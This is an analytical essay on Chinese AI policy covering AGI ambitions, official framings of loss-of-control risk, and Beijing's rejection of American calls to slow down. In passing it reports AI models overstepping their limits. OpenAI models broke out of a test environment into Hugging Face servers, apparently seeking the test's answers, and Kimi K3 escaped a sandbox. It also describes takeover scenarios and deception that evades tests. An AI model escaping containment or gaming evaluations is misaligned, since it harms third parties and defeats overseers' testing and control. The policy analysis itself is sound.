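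Local governments were more specific. On 23 May 2023, less than a month after the Politburo meeting, Beijing's city government issued measures on general AI. According to the Jamestown brief, the city promised to pool computing power from several cloud providers, open up datasets for training models, pay for research on large models and build platforms for testing general AI. Johnson calls this the first systematic local policy to treat AGI as achievable. Anhui province had a three-year action plan for general AI, and a competition there in late 2023 drew more than 300 project teams. Some winners who moved their projects to Anhui could receive subsidies worth millions of dollars, so the province was also using general AI to attract business. In April 2025, for a research programme, Shanghai divided general AI into five fields, including embodied and brain-inspired intelligence.

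The State Council (2025) published its AI Plus opinions that August, with milestones for three years:

| Year | What the State Council wants China to have achieved |
|---|---|
| 2027 | AI deeply integrated with six fields, and new smart devices and AI agents at more than 70% adoption |
| 2030 | Adoption above 90%, with the "intelligent economy" a major source of growth |
| 2035 | A full move into an "intelligent economy and smart society" |

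The six fields are science and technology, industry, consumption, people's livelihoods, governance and global cooperation. The milestones don't specify whether 70% refers to people, companies or devices. Neither the milestones nor the sections on models, computing power and funding mention AGI, but a laboratory trying to build it would welcome some of the measures in those sections. The State Council supports new model architectures and "multi-path technology exploration", wants faster progress on very large computing clusters, and encourages talented researchers to explore AI's "uncharted territories", much as Xi did in 2018.

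The outline of the 15th Five-Year Plan sets China's priorities for 2026 to 2030. The legislature passed it on 12 March 2026 and the authorities published it the next day, according to MIT FutureTech's *China intensifies push to become world leader in tech and AI* (2026). In DigiChina's *Forum* (2026), a collection of expert comments on the plan, Martin Chorzempa counts 52 mentions of AI, up from six in the previous plan.

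The clause on general AI comes at the end of a sentence in a section on models and algorithms. In the same sentence, the planners encourage work on AI agents, embodied AI, swarm intelligence and models that handle several kinds of data. In the next, they call for general-purpose and industry-specific models to develop side by side, with valuable practical uses driving improvements. In the following chapter, on adoption, they use the language of a race to describe applying AI, saying they want China to seize the "commanding heights" of its industrial application.

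### The case that China is not racing to AGI

*China isn’t racing to artificial general intelligence — but U.S. companies are*, published by The Wire China in September 2025, calls the idea of an escalating AGI race between China and the United States "a powerful, yet misleading narrative". It contrasts China's long-term development goals with Silicon Valley's pursuit of superintelligence.

Brian Tse, who runs Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy focused on AI safety, says the Chinese government treats AI as a general-purpose technology, "not a 'god-in-a-box'" (AFP report in Gulf News, *AI agents acting without oversight 'would rank very high'*, September 2026). He says officials see AI as closer to electricity or the automobile, which bring society enormous benefits and which governments can manage through regulation.

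Countries gained from electricity by wiring up factories and homes over decades, and it made little lasting difference who had built the first good generator. If AI is similar, a government can let foreign companies reach each new level of capability first, as long as its own industries adopt the technology quickly. But a government that believed the first AGI could give its owner a permanent advantage would be reckless to focus on smart appliances and farm drones, because a delay of even a few months might be disastrous.

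Chinese policy suggests that officials accept the electricity view. The German Marshall Fund's *China's Next Technology Push* interprets the five-year plan as a programme to spread practical applications through the economy. Johanna Costigan, a writer on Chinese technology, argues in the DigiChina forum that the conversation about AGI in the United States mostly follows statements by the heads of AI companies, whereas Chinese officials have used policies and slogans to steer companies towards the AI that exists now.

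On 31 July 2026 the Chongqing Municipal People's Government issued an AI plan for the next five years, *重庆市“十五五”人工智能发展规划（2026—2030年）* (2026). By 2030, the city wants its core AI industry to exceed 250 billion yuan and adoption of AI devices and agents to exceed 90%, which is the State Council's figure for adoption. Priorities in a five-year plan usually feed into the criteria for promoting officials, according to a commenter in the forum thread *China declares AGI development to be a part of 5 year plan*. If so, Chongqing officials have a much stronger career interest in how many people use AI agents than in whether anyone builds AGI.

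The main weakness of this case is that a government can see AI as a general-purpose technology and still want the most capable version of it. The German Marshall Fund itself claims only that China does not focus "exclusively" on frontier innovation.

### The case that AGI is central to strategy

Johnson argues that adoption and AGI are parts of the same strategy, so an adoption target is not evidence that Beijing lacks interest in AGI. In his account, deployment brings growth and political legitimacy, while breakthroughs in general models give China control of its own technology and open the way to AGI. The state builds computing centres, funds research and sets standards, and companies turn the results into products.

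Chinese state bodies have supported institutions that work on AGI. The Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence opened in 2020, with backing from the city and two national ministries, to build agents with core human cognitive abilities. In 2024 the software institute of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, the main state research body, set up a centre for AGI software. Xi told the Politburo in April 2025 to "seize the decisive opportunity" in AI, a few months after DeepSeek released its R1 model.

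Johnson is right that a government can pursue both aims, but he goes too far when he says that the AI Plus opinions "effectively designated applied AGI as a national modernization benchmark". The State Council's list of new smart devices includes AI-powered phones, home appliances and wearables. On his reading, buying one of these would help China meet an AGI target. And if both research and adoption count as evidence that AGI is central, it is hard to think of an AI policy that would count against it.

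CSET's May 2025 study of Wuhan has more concrete evidence. Hannas, Chang and Chou argue that the city has become the test bed for embodied AI, which some Chinese scientists consider a better route to general intelligence than training on stored text and images.

In May 2021 the Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Automation, Huawei and a development zone announced a general AI platform for the zone's home city, to serve its industry, science and commerce. In November 2022 a group led by Peking University opened an institute in the same zone to build a "large-scale social simulator", with Zhu Song-Chun as chief scientist. The simulator combines data on individuals, groups and public services in a virtual society of millions of people. Its developers want officials to use it to predict the long-term effects of a decision before making it.

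The developers also expect the AI to learn from the society it models. According to CSET, they hope that data from all human activity will help AGI emerge, and that the AGI would then improve the city's systems and keep learning. They build values into the AI from the start to guide what it explores, and CSET expects those values to serve the Communist Party's priorities. The backers see Wuhan as a first step toward expanding to the rest of the country.

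This work is state-supported, and the scientists doing it do mean AGI when they use the term. An analyst who watched only chatbots and chip imports would miss it. It also weakens the claim that China cares only about applications. But CSET goes further and calls AGI a goal of China's national government. The endnote to that claim cites an earlier CSET study of Chinese research and DeepSeek's description of itself on a model-sharing website, but no government document.

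A city might also want most of what the Wuhan projects offer without any interest in AGI. Zhu said the simulator would help manage very large cities and monitor population flows. By September 2024 Wuhan's AI computing centre was reportedly serving 300 companies, which is ordinary adoption of AI. CSET says that the National Natural Science Foundation, China's main funder of basic research, confirmed state backing for the simulator in January 2025, but the passage it quotes is a general call for research on realistic simulations and doesn't mention Wuhan. The passage did appear in a section of the foundation's 2025 guide to AGI research, so a national funder was inviting scientists to apply for money under that heading.

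### Testing the two views

Neither camp has published a full list of predictions, but each view implies some.

| Evidence | If adoption is the main goal | If AGI is a central goal |
|---|---|---|
| Official wording | Few and cautious references to AGI | AGI as a stated objective, in increasingly firm language |
| Targets | Adoption rates and the size of the industry | Levels of model capability, with dates |
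| Computing power | Cheap access for many users | Very large clusters for a few leading laboratories |
| Budgets | Money for companies that use or sell AI | A large fund reserved for research on AGI |

The wording of official documents favours the adoption view. The Politburo asked officials to "attach importance" to general AI in 2023, and the 15th Five-Year Plan used the verb "explore" in 2026. The plan uses stronger language for chips, machine tools, basic software and other technologies that China wants to stop buying from abroad, calling for "extraordinary measures" and "decisive breakthroughs". Trivium China's *What China’s 15th Five-Year Plan says about AGI, chips, and self-reliance* treats "explore" as a hedge. It suggests that Beijing may doubt that ever larger models are the only route to more general AI, or may not want to tie national strategy to a disputed concept.

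AGI could be a goal if the planners are unsure how to reach it, but not really if they dislike the concept. In March 2024 Wu Zhaohui, then a vice minister of science and technology, said that China needed to explore general AI by several paths, according to a news report that CSET cites. The clause in the five-year plan is close to his wording, so "explore" may express uncertainty about the method more than about the aim. The term has also moved from a list of research topics in 2017 to its own clause in a five-year plan, as Johnson would expect. Costigan calls the official signals on AGI "tellingly sparse" but thinks it is also significant that they exist.

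Official targets give the strongest support to the view that the state is focused on adopting AI rather than building AGI. The figures in the AI Plus opinions and in Chongqing's headline goals measure the use of AI or the size of the industry. The five-year plan has a numerical target for farm mechanisation (more than 80% of ploughing, planting and harvesting), but its clause on general AI has no figure, date or responsible ministry.

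In October 2025, Johnson predicted more prescriptive targets in the short run for computing power, model capability and the deployment of agents. Chongqing's target for agents fits this prediction. The planners' only request on capability was for better systems to evaluate models, and they did not specify what a model should be able to do.

Even so, the lack of an AGI target is only limited evidence that AGI is not a state goal. Planners can count smart devices, but they could hardly set a deadline for something that Chinese companies define in different ways or not at all. The AI Plus adoption percentages are also less firm than they appear. *China's next five-year bet on AI*, a comment Arcesati wrote shortly before the plan was adopted, describes them as aspirations and reports that some observers see them as signals of where the centre wants officials and companies to put their effort.

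The plan's measures on computing power offer some evidence for each side. The planners want to lower costs for small firms, let them rent computing power and have governments buy computing services, all of which suits adoption. They also want to study the case for very large clusters, which a company would need to train the most advanced models, but the wording is again cautious and they did not promise to build any.

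In the DigiChina forum, Kendra Schaefer of Trivium China attributes much of this to scarcity. US export controls limit China's access to advanced chips, and local governments have scattered the available ones among data centres built to meet targets, often without regard to demand. She cites a state-backed think tank's estimate that China's rate of cloud use is about 28%, compared with roughly 60% in the United States. Under the plan, the state would pool computing power nationally, control where new centres go and move organisations to large cloud providers. Schaefer argues that the state can do this quickly but can do little more to speed up the engineering of better chips.

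A shortage of chips makes the test much less useful. A government that badly wanted AGI but could not get enough chips would also talk about efficiency and look for approaches that need less computing power, so from outside it would look a lot like one that had never wanted AGI.

When the Trump administration allowed Nvidia to sell its powerful H200 chips to approved Chinese customers, Xi was "not exactly jubilant", in Arcesati's words. She describes an emerging strategy of allowing controlled use of foreign chips for the most advanced tasks while Huawei and other Chinese suppliers catch up. If China's leaders believed that AGI was close and that the first country to build it would win, they should have wanted as many of these chips as they could get. Their caution suggests that they put long-term independence ahead of speed.

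Budgets provide the thinnest evidence on whether AGI is a state goal. Arcesati cites a Bloomberg report that the government plans up to 500 billion yuan (about €60 billion) in additional subsidies for chip companies. Paul Triolo of the Asia Society Policy Institute writes in the DigiChina forum that loans to small and medium-sized technology firms had reached 3.63 trillion yuan by the end of 2025, and that some big banks were aiming to increase lending to innovative companies by around 30%. Better chips would help both a hospital's diagnostic software and an attempt at AGI, and most of the borrowers are probably not working on AGI. The AI Plus opinions call for patient, long-term capital but don't specify an amount.

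None of this money is labelled as AGI funding, which is some evidence against a crash programme. That evidence isn't decisive, because private companies, rather than a government AGI budget, fund most of the American race to AGI.

### Where the record fits neither view

Judging by the documents, the Chinese state is interested in AGI but is not racing to build it. It funds some AGI research and has named general AI as something worth exploring, but the targets it gives officials are for adopting AI.

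Some of the evidence counts against both the view that the central government is directing a national push for AGI and the view that the state cares only about adoption. Beijing city, Anhui and Shanghai have used the term "AGI" more freely than the State Council, whereas a centrally directed push should produce the firmest commitments in central documents and weaker ones at lower levels. Two national ministries have also backed an institute whose founder thinks today's large models are the wrong way to build AGI, which they would have had little reason to do if adoption were the only goal.

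Some founders of Chinese AI companies are much more open about wanting AGI than any ministry is. Ben Murphy of CSET points out in the DigiChina forum that the new plan gives leading companies "greater autonomy" in state-funded technology projects, including over their choice of technical routes. Under these rules, a founder could pursue AGI with state-subsidised computing power while officials recorded the project as industrial upgrading. The founder would have chosen the goal, but Johnson would call the arrangement state direction and his critics would call it adoption policy.

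The record also predates the events that have most changed the debate. The central government finished the five-year plan before the summer of 2026. In September, Tse told AFP that jumps in AI capability, "warning shot" incidents and the growing automation of AI development had all made the technology a higher priority for Beijing. If officials have come to believe that AI might soon improve itself, they could pursue AGI harder or fear it more.

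## How do Chinese officials describe the risk of losing control?

In September 2024, Chinese regulators first described an AI that competes with people for power, in the AI Safety Governance Framework. The framework, issued under the direction of the Cyberspace Administration, is a guidance document and not a law. It describes loss of control in some detail, and its drafters have revised it every September since.

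### Three versions of the framework

In the first version, the drafters wrote that they could not rule out a future AI that obtains outside resources on its own, copies itself, becomes self-aware and seeks power, and so competes with people for control. *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*, a September 2026 Reuters report in Prothom Alo, describes this as China's first explicit scenario of a future loss of control.

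Safety researchers abroad would recognise most of the list. Many of them argue that money, computing power and spare copies of itself would help a capable system pursue almost any goal. Self-awareness fits less well, because a program can copy itself to another server without being aware of anything.

The 2025 version added a first step to the scenario, in which AI may undergo "sudden, unexpected leaps in intelligence" that enable it to take the other steps (translation from a *Wall Street Journal* report carried by Mint, 2026). Leaps would be harder to regulate than smooth improvement, which lets officials test each new model and tighten the rules as systems approach a dangerous level. With leaps, a reassuring test of this year's model may reveal little about next year's. The leap could come from recursive self-improvement or be the surprising result of one very large training run.

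The drafters also added a principle, "trusted application, preventing loss of control". The Cyberspace Administration later published an expert commentary on its website, which said the principle was meant to guard against threats to human survival and development and referred to AI "breaking loose". The commentary has less authority than the framework, but it shows that the idea that AI could threaten human survival was on a Chinese government website before the debates of 2026.

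The third version came out on 14 September 2026. According to Mint, the drafters wrote that AI is increasingly able to carry out tasks on people's behalf, interact with the physical world and deceive. Deception is a serious problem for regulators who rely on tests, because a model that behaves well only during tests would pass. But the word also covers a chatbot that misleads a customer, so it doesn't prove that the drafters were thinking of AI competing with humans for control.

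| Version | What the drafters wrote | What was new |
|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | A future AI might obtain resources, copy itself, become self-aware, seek power and compete with people for control | An explicit scenario |
| September 2025 | A sudden leap in intelligence might set off these steps | A trigger, and the principle of preventing loss of control |
| September 2026 | AI is increasingly able to act for people, interact with the physical world and deceive | Abilities that systems are already gaining |

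The rules companies must follow are more modest. In May 2026 the Cyberspace Administration and other bodies issued guidelines on AI agents, which carry out complex tasks with little supervision. Prothom Alo reports that developers must get better at detecting, intervening in, blocking and recovering from improper behaviour by an agent. Users are to keep the final say over an agent's autonomous decisions. The guidelines list "operational loss of control" alongside data poisoning, manipulated algorithms and system vulnerabilities.

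In that context, the phrase probably refers to something like an agent that deletes the wrong files or spends money without permission. A developer could deal with this through activity logs, permission settings and an off switch, but these wouldn't help much against a system that had hidden its abilities and copied itself elsewhere. Regulators have so far written rules for the everyday failures and only warned about a catastrophic loss of control. Outside checks are also limited. Chinese standards allow developers to commission third-party safety assessments and anticipate that outside researchers will test open models, but China has not proposed placing independent monitors inside AI companies, as Anthropic has proposed in the United States.

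### Xi's speech in Shanghai

At the opening of the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 17 July 2026, Xi Jinping called for attention to AI's "endogenous and derivative risks" and for systems of law, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response. He asked everyone to "ensure that artificial intelligence always remains under human control", in the translation from ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment*. ChinaTalk concluded that Xi had raised technical AI safety to the top of the policy agenda.

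That may be too strong, because monitoring, early warning and emergency response were already on the list Xi gave the Politburo in April 2025. Xi clearly demanded human control, but in this passage he didn't explain how people might lose it or how likely he thought that was. Officials acting on the sentence can read it as a warning about superintelligence or as a request for better ways to shut AI systems down.

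Chinese commentators have read it in different ways. Two days after the speech, a commentator for the website of *Qiushi*, the Party's main theory journal, wrote about Xi's wish that AI, like a fine horse, should run both fast and steadily. The commentator called speed without stability reckless, but said that stability without speed is stagnation. The risks the commentator listed were biased algorithms, "information cocoons" that confine people to one point of view, abuse of data and a wider gap between rich and poor, with no mention of AI escaping human control.

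Zhang Hongshi (2026), head of the Guangxi Academy of Social Sciences, a provincial research body, mentions loss of control in *加快构建安全可控的人工智能发展体系*, a *People's Daily* article of 1 December. He classes false statements by models, misuse of data and deepfakes as endogenous and application risks. He puts system loss of control in a second group, with malicious misuse, as a source of derivative risks to public safety and ethics. A researcher who thinks models can acquire unintended goals during training would have put loss of control in the first group. Zhang wants close monitoring of high-risk systems, audit trails, people ready to step in and regular emergency drills, roughly the measures a government uses for dangerous chemicals.

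In the same speech, Xi called on countries to oppose "overstretching the national security concept" in AI and putting one country's security above that of others. The *Journal*'s reporters took this as a veiled attack on American export controls on advanced chips. Xi also said that AI should not be a "solo performance" by one country and that unequal access could create "new historical injustices", according to The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026).

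The two demands are compatible, since a government can want AI under human control and also want to buy chips, but they conflict with American policy. Some American supporters of the chip controls defend them as a safety measure, arguing that a secure lead would give American laboratories more time to be careful. Xi considers the same controls a misuse of security.

His objection is less persuasive because Chinese officials stretch the concept themselves. A month before the speech, *People's Daily* published *以高水平安全护航人工智能高质量发展* (2026), which calls AI a key variable in national security and quotes an instruction from Xi to study AI's potential risks in order to protect the people's interests and national security. Xi's objection is presumably to other countries using national security as a reason to deny technology to China.

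The phrase "human control" is also unclear about who should be in control. In military affairs it has a fairly definite meaning, that a person rather than a machine makes certain decisions. China's deputy ambassador to the UN, Sun Lei, urged governments in September to be cautious with military AI to avoid miscalculation and an arms race. In November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that Xi and Trump had agreed to keep people involved in military decisions, though VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks included this. Outside the military, a Chinese official who hears that AI must stay under control will probably assume this means control by the Party.

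### A break-in and a tool

The Party's theory press has discussed loss of control more freely than Xi has, mostly in signed commentaries that Party editors approved.

In mid-July 2026, OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. On 24 July, the *Qiushi* website published a commentary by Zhong Yan (2026), *谁来背人工智能可能失控这口“锅”？* ("Who will take the blame for AI possibly getting out of control?"). Zhong begins by saying that something people had long worried about has finally happened.

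Zhong's account of the incident follows OpenAI's. The company was testing how well two models could find and exploit security flaws, and had relaxed their safety limits to see everything they could do. The models had no direct access to the internet, but they broke through that restriction, worked out that Hugging Face might hold material about the test, and found a way into its servers. Zhong compares them to a pupil who climbs out of the exam room and searches the teacher's drawers for the answers. The comparison now looks less exact, because METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in August that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to understand how the test was scored.

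Zhong then sets out a standard argument from the Western literature. The philosopher Nick Bostrom imagined a very capable AI whose only goal is to make paperclips, and which uses up more and more of the Earth to do so. It removes whatever is in its way, without any malice toward people. Zhong concludes that an AI agent's task as a whole may be unsafe even if every sentence is safe, because the agent can combine hundreds or thousands of small operations in ways its designers never imagined.

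Zhong cites both sides on whether the risk is real. Geoffrey Hinton put the chance of a complete loss of control at 10% to 20% at the 2025 conference in Shanghai. Yann LeCun thinks people who expect AI to take over are largely projecting human behaviour onto machines. Zhong concludes that a growing number of people consider the risk real rather than science fiction.

A safety researcher in California could have made the same argument up to this point, but Zhong goes on to blame the United States. Zhong argues that the European Union regulates so strictly that it holds back innovation, while the United States leaves AI to the market and neglects safety, and cites the break-in as proof of that neglect. The piece ends by repeating Xi's demand for human control and his objection to stretching the concept of national security.

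This explanation doesn't fit well with blaming American companies. If the danger comes from capable systems that pursue a goal by any available route, Chinese systems are dangerous too. Prothom Alo reported that in August 2026 Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, got past the sandbox (a sealed-off test environment) that the UK AI Security Institute had put it in. American companies may well be careless, but carelessness alone doesn't explain why the models behaved as they did.

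Six weeks before Zhong's commentary, *Hongqi Wengao* (红旗文稿), a sister magazine of *Qiushi*, published a much calmer view. In a group of essays titled *人工智能越强，我们越需要什么*, Yang Jianlei (2026), a professor of computer science at Beihang University, argues that AI is neither "digital life" nor an all-powerful black box. He thinks people who don't understand the technology either panic about machines replacing humans or trust algorithms blindly, and that either reaction could lead to strategic mistakes.

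Yang's argument is partly technical and partly Marxist. He writes that large models compress huge amounts of data, extract regularities and use them to make predictions. However well they do this, he argues, they remain a product of human labour and an extension of the human intellect. In Marxist theory, tools of production show how far a society's productive forces have developed, and Yang counts AI as a new tool of this kind. He says AI imitates intelligent behaviour but has no independent consciousness, value judgement or moral responsibility.

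The scenario in the regulator's 2024 framework includes self-awareness, so readers who agree with Yang might conclude that it cannot happen, at least with today's technology. But the paperclip machine in Zhong's commentary is dangerous without being conscious, so Yang's point about consciousness doesn't reduce the risk that Zhong describes. That risk doesn't depend on a machine wanting power the way a person does.

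Yang still sees risks in AI. He asks the government to make it part of national security work in emerging fields, and to set up monitoring, early warning and emergency response. He also writes that machines are changing from tools that passively carry out orders into active agents that perceive and decide, which seems inconsistent with his insistence in the same essay that AI is a tool.

In the next essay in the group, Wang Xiaowei describes a slower way of losing control. He is concerned that people are handing over writing, translation, companionship and, in the end, judgement to AI, and he asks how they can remain in charge of their own lives. In his account, people give up control voluntarily and gradually for the sake of convenience, so they can lose it without any machine going rogue.

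On 15 July *Qiushi* itself ran a commentary under the pen name Wen Ping (2026), *让技术永远成为人的工具*, or "Let technology forever be a tool of humans". Yang had argued that AI is a tool by nature, but Wen's title implies that people have to make it one, which is closer to Xi's wording two days later.

### The *Qiushi* article of November 2026

The strongest published warning appeared in *Qiushi* around 16 November 2026. According to *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, the article warned that in an "intelligence explosion" (智能爆发) AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations and threaten human survival. The article did not call for slowing AI development.

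The post reports that Matt Sheehan sees the *Qiushi* article as a notable shift and considers its language on existential risk the strongest to appear in such an authoritative outlet. Regulators and scientists had made similar points before, but *Qiushi* is where Party members learn which ideas the leadership takes seriously. Because the article mentions human extinction, a mid-level official can raise the subject at a meeting without looking eccentric.

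jacquesthibs also points out that others may read the *Qiushi* article as the journal's own view rather than a change in policy. Articles in *Qiushi* are binding only if Xi wrote them.

The term 智能爆发 is also ambiguous, because some Chinese readers take it more loosely to mean an "intelligence burst", with no suggestion of AI systems that build better ones. Read that way, it resembles the sudden leap in the 2025 framework. The threat to survival wasn't new either. It had appeared in the commentary on the regulator's website, and in January 2026 *People's Daily* printed a dialogue, Peng and Zeng (2026), in which the scientist Zeng Yi preferred a slightly slower pace to the risk of leading humanity into irreversible disaster. The combination of such explicit language and such a prominent outlet seems to be new.

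Statements in the weeks after the article give little evidence of a change of policy. Zhang's *People's Daily* article of 1 December mentioned loss of control but not human survival. In early December Gao Wen told a forum in Hong Kong that development comes first and that fears alone don't justify restrictions, according to a TASS report citing the *South China Morning Post*. Gao, who directs the Peng Cheng Laboratory and sits on a national advisory committee on AI strategy, made an exception for systems that might go beyond their design or change their own goals.

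Two weeks is too short to rule out a shift, and neither man speaks for the leadership. If the Politburo or Xi adopts the language of the November article, Sheehan's reading will look right. For now, the article is good evidence that Party editors accept human extinction as a legitimate topic, but weak evidence that China's leaders expect it or plan to do anything new about it.

Foreign policy may also have influenced the timing. The article came out three days before Xi met Trump in Shenzhen, and the editors could have expected Americans to read it. Chinese regulators had been publishing similar warnings for two years, so such a motive wouldn't make this one insincere.

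### The state security minister's list

Chen Yixin runs the Ministry of State Security, which is responsible for counter-espionage and political security. On 13 September 2026, the day before the third version of the framework came out, state media published his essay on AI. The columnist Catherine Thorbecke writes in *AI Armageddon looks different from China* that the essay doesn't mention human extinction.

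Thorbecke reports that Chen worried most about social stability, which he thinks deepfakes, influence operations and large-scale "cognitive warfare" could destroy. His second worry was cyberattacks, because AI could make sensitive and personal information much easier to collect. Mint also lists threats to Communist Party rule, critical infrastructure and the military, especially if foreign adversaries exploit the technology. According to Prothom Alo, Chen also named two American systems, Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber, as potentially serious risks to China's critical information infrastructure.

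In Chen's essay, the danger comes mainly from people who use AI against the Chinese state, even if the systems work exactly as their makers intended. He also called AI the "core engine of a new round of technological revolution" and the main battleground of the rivalry with the United States, so he is unlikely to have wanted China to build less of it.

Other security officials and scholars hold similar views. In late November, Fu Xiaoqiang, president of the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, a think tank with links to the security services, wrote on the front page of *Study Times* that institutions were lagging behind technology. Hoje Macau's *Segurança Nacional* (2026) reports that he warned of deepfakes, manipulation of people's thinking and biased algorithms, which could weaken trust, change the public's emotional state and interfere with the state's decisions. He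 wanted faster legislation, stronger central Party leadership over security and preparation for the worst case. He seems to have meant chain reactions, in which a cyberattack, a false story or a broken supply chain causes damage far beyond the original incident.

These concerns predate the current generation of AI, and Xi shares them. On 1 December 2026, two weeks after the article on an intelligence explosion, *Qiushi* published a speech about the internet that Xi had given to the Politburo in November 2025. *Lianhe Zaobao*, a Singaporean newspaper, quotes him warning that a Party that cannot master the internet cannot stay in power for long, and insisting that this is no exaggeration. The Hong Kong news service etnet reports that he asked officials to act against deepfakes, data leaks and technology that encourages addiction, to stop harmful information from spreading covertly, and to fight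 back in "cognitive warfare".

Because the speech is Xi's own, the leadership, judging by *Qiushi*, seems to fear losing political control through digital technology far more than losing control over machines.

### How officials can hold both worries

The Chinese word *anquan* (安全) means both "safety" and "security", so 人工智能安全 ("AI *anquan*") can refer to keeping an AI system from causing accidents or to protecting the state from people who use AI. China Media Project, which studies the Chinese press, warned in 2025 that Chinese ideas of safe AI differ fundamentally from those of Western researchers who believed the two sides were converging. A Western delegation can agree with Chinese officials that "AI safety" is important without noticing that the officials partly mean censorship.

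The agencies' concerns also reflect their different jobs. The Cyberspace Administration issues guidance on the systems that companies build, so it has reason to consider what those systems might do by themselves. The Ministry of State Security looks for enemies and finds that they are using AI. Chen's silence about extinction is therefore weak evidence of his private views, since the head of a counter-espionage service elsewhere wouldn't be expected to write about industrial accidents either.

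Officials also see loss of control as a later danger than deepfakes and data theft, which are already happening. The framework explicitly places its takeover scenario in the future. Some engineers at leading Chinese laboratories told the *Wall Street Journal* that an existential threat looks distant because they are still months or more behind their American competitors. Officials who believe them have little reason to make that threat their first priority.

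Technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response would help against a rogue AI agent, a foreign hacker or a wave of fake videos, so there is usually no need to choose among these risks. That may be why the same phrases appear in texts by Xi, Zhong, Yang and Zhang.

The choice is harder when a measure reduces one danger but increases the other. In responding to Anthropic's Mythos, which finds security flaws automatically, officials put their fear of American capability ahead of their fear of the technology. According to Mint, Mythos alarmed Beijing, which pressed Chinese companies to build an equivalent, and in August the Chinese company Z.AI said it had done so. If officials had been most afraid of losing control of AI, they would have had reason to want fewer such systems.

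Under Gao Wen's exception, regulators would restrict only the systems that might escape their design, so they would have to identify those systems in advance. The 2025 framework describes an unexpected leap in intelligence, and the 2026 version adds that AI is getting better at deception. If both descriptions are right, officials may not be able to tell which systems to restrict until it is too late.

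Fu's proposal raises a similar difficulty. He wants a national network that would catch new threats early by using AI and data from many government bodies to monitor technological, financial, biological and computer risks in real time. The network might work well against spies and disinformation, but it would also put AI at the centre of the country's security system. An official who took the framework's warning about deception seriously would want to know who was checking the network.

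## Why did Beijing reject American calls to slow down?

On the weekend that Chen Yixin's essay appeared, the American AI industry was arguing about whether to slow down. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wrote that developers must improve their models' capabilities more slowly so that work on preventing harm can keep up. By Monday 14 September, two Chinese state newspapers and China's foreign ministry had replied, and none welcomed the idea.

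*AI slow down* (Kumari, 2026) summarises Amodei's plan in three steps: independent evaluators would work inside AI companies, companies in democratic countries would coordinate, and eventually coordination would become global. Amodei did not ask anyone to stop training models. Anthropic committed to the evaluators immediately. *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* (Alberto) reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind supported the proposal, and that Altman promised to let evaluators into OpenAI too.

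In the plan, China is an eventual partner, but also the reason the democracies can't slow down very much. In passages Qian quotes in a later ChinaTalk article, Amodei says that if American companies slow down by more than their lead over China, projects linked to the Communist Party will pull ahead. He therefore wants to keep the democracies' lead "as large as possible".

If American laboratories were 12 months ahead, to use an invented figure, they could spend up to all of that lead on extra safety work under Amodei's rule. If Chinese laboratories then closed half the gap, only six months would be left. On this reasoning, anything that helps Chinese developers, such as better chips, leaves American laboratories less time for safety work, so export controls are a safety measure.

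### The American argument and the Chinese one

Washington also rejected the slowdown. Trump answered that "whoever wins AI wins". His adviser David Sacks said that China had "already rejected" slowing down and that nobody could verify a Chinese promise (Associated Press, *A Global AI Safety Strategy Depends on Cooperation*, 2026). A British commentator made a similar objection in the title of his article, *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China* (Leavy 2026).

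Other Western critics distrusted Amodei for different reasons. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, welcomes regulation but doesn't want the industry to regulate itself, and points out that Anthropic is winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, accepts that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but thinks Amodei mostly asserts rather than demonstrates that a Chinese lead would be gravely dangerous.

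The Chinese replies were much more uniform. Kevin Xu, who runs a technology hedge fund in the United States, told AFP that the two countries' safety concerns are more alike than different, but that in China they "don't get litigated or go viral in public" (Gulf News). Neither government wanted to slow down, even if comparing a company founder with a foreign ministry suggests a sharper divide between the countries. Trump feared losing the American lead, and Chinese state media objected to a plan designed to preserve it.

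### Three objections in the Chinese replies

*Global Times* replied first, in an editorial on 13 September. It called Anthropic's proposal a "Cold War playbook" whose real purpose was "to curb China's AI development through technological barriers and regulatory monopolies", according to a Reuters report carried by the Singaporean broadcaster CNA. The next day *China Daily*, the state's main English-language newspaper, described the positions of Amodei, Altman and Musk as a "coordinated play" to preserve American dominance. At a briefing that day, foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global AI governance.

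Guo has the most authority of the three, but his quoted remarks are the vaguest and don't mention the pace of development. The sharper phrases come from the newspapers. Alberto attributes one of them, "Cold War playbook", to Xi Jinping, another case of foreign readers treating a newspaper's words as more official than they were. Sacks's claim that China had already rejected a slowdown fairly describes the mood, but it makes the reply sound more formal than it was. On 15 September Cui Tiankai, a former ambassador to Washington, told a security conference in Beijing that the two countries should build up their dialogue on AI because of a growing need for cooperation, but he didn't endorse a slowdown either.

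Beijing objected that Americans exaggerate the risk, that they want to contain China, and that rules made without China are illegitimate.

The charge of "fearmongering" is the hardest objection to reconcile with Chinese officials' own statements, because it implies that the dangers are exaggerated. On 1 September Wang Lihong, a senior official at the Cyberspace Administration, had called for particular vigilance about frontier models that escape test environments, evade safety limits and attack real systems. The regulator's new framework, which warns about deception, came out on the same day as Guo's remarks. *Global Times* even argued that shutting China out would increase the "risks of loss of control".

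Guo may have meant only that talk of human extinction goes too far. Most Chinese policymakers treat AI as dangerous but governable, and they don't oppose every delay. In 2023 Chinese companies held back chatbots for months while the regulator finished its rules. But those companies delayed products, whereas Amodei wants AI capabilities to advance more slowly.

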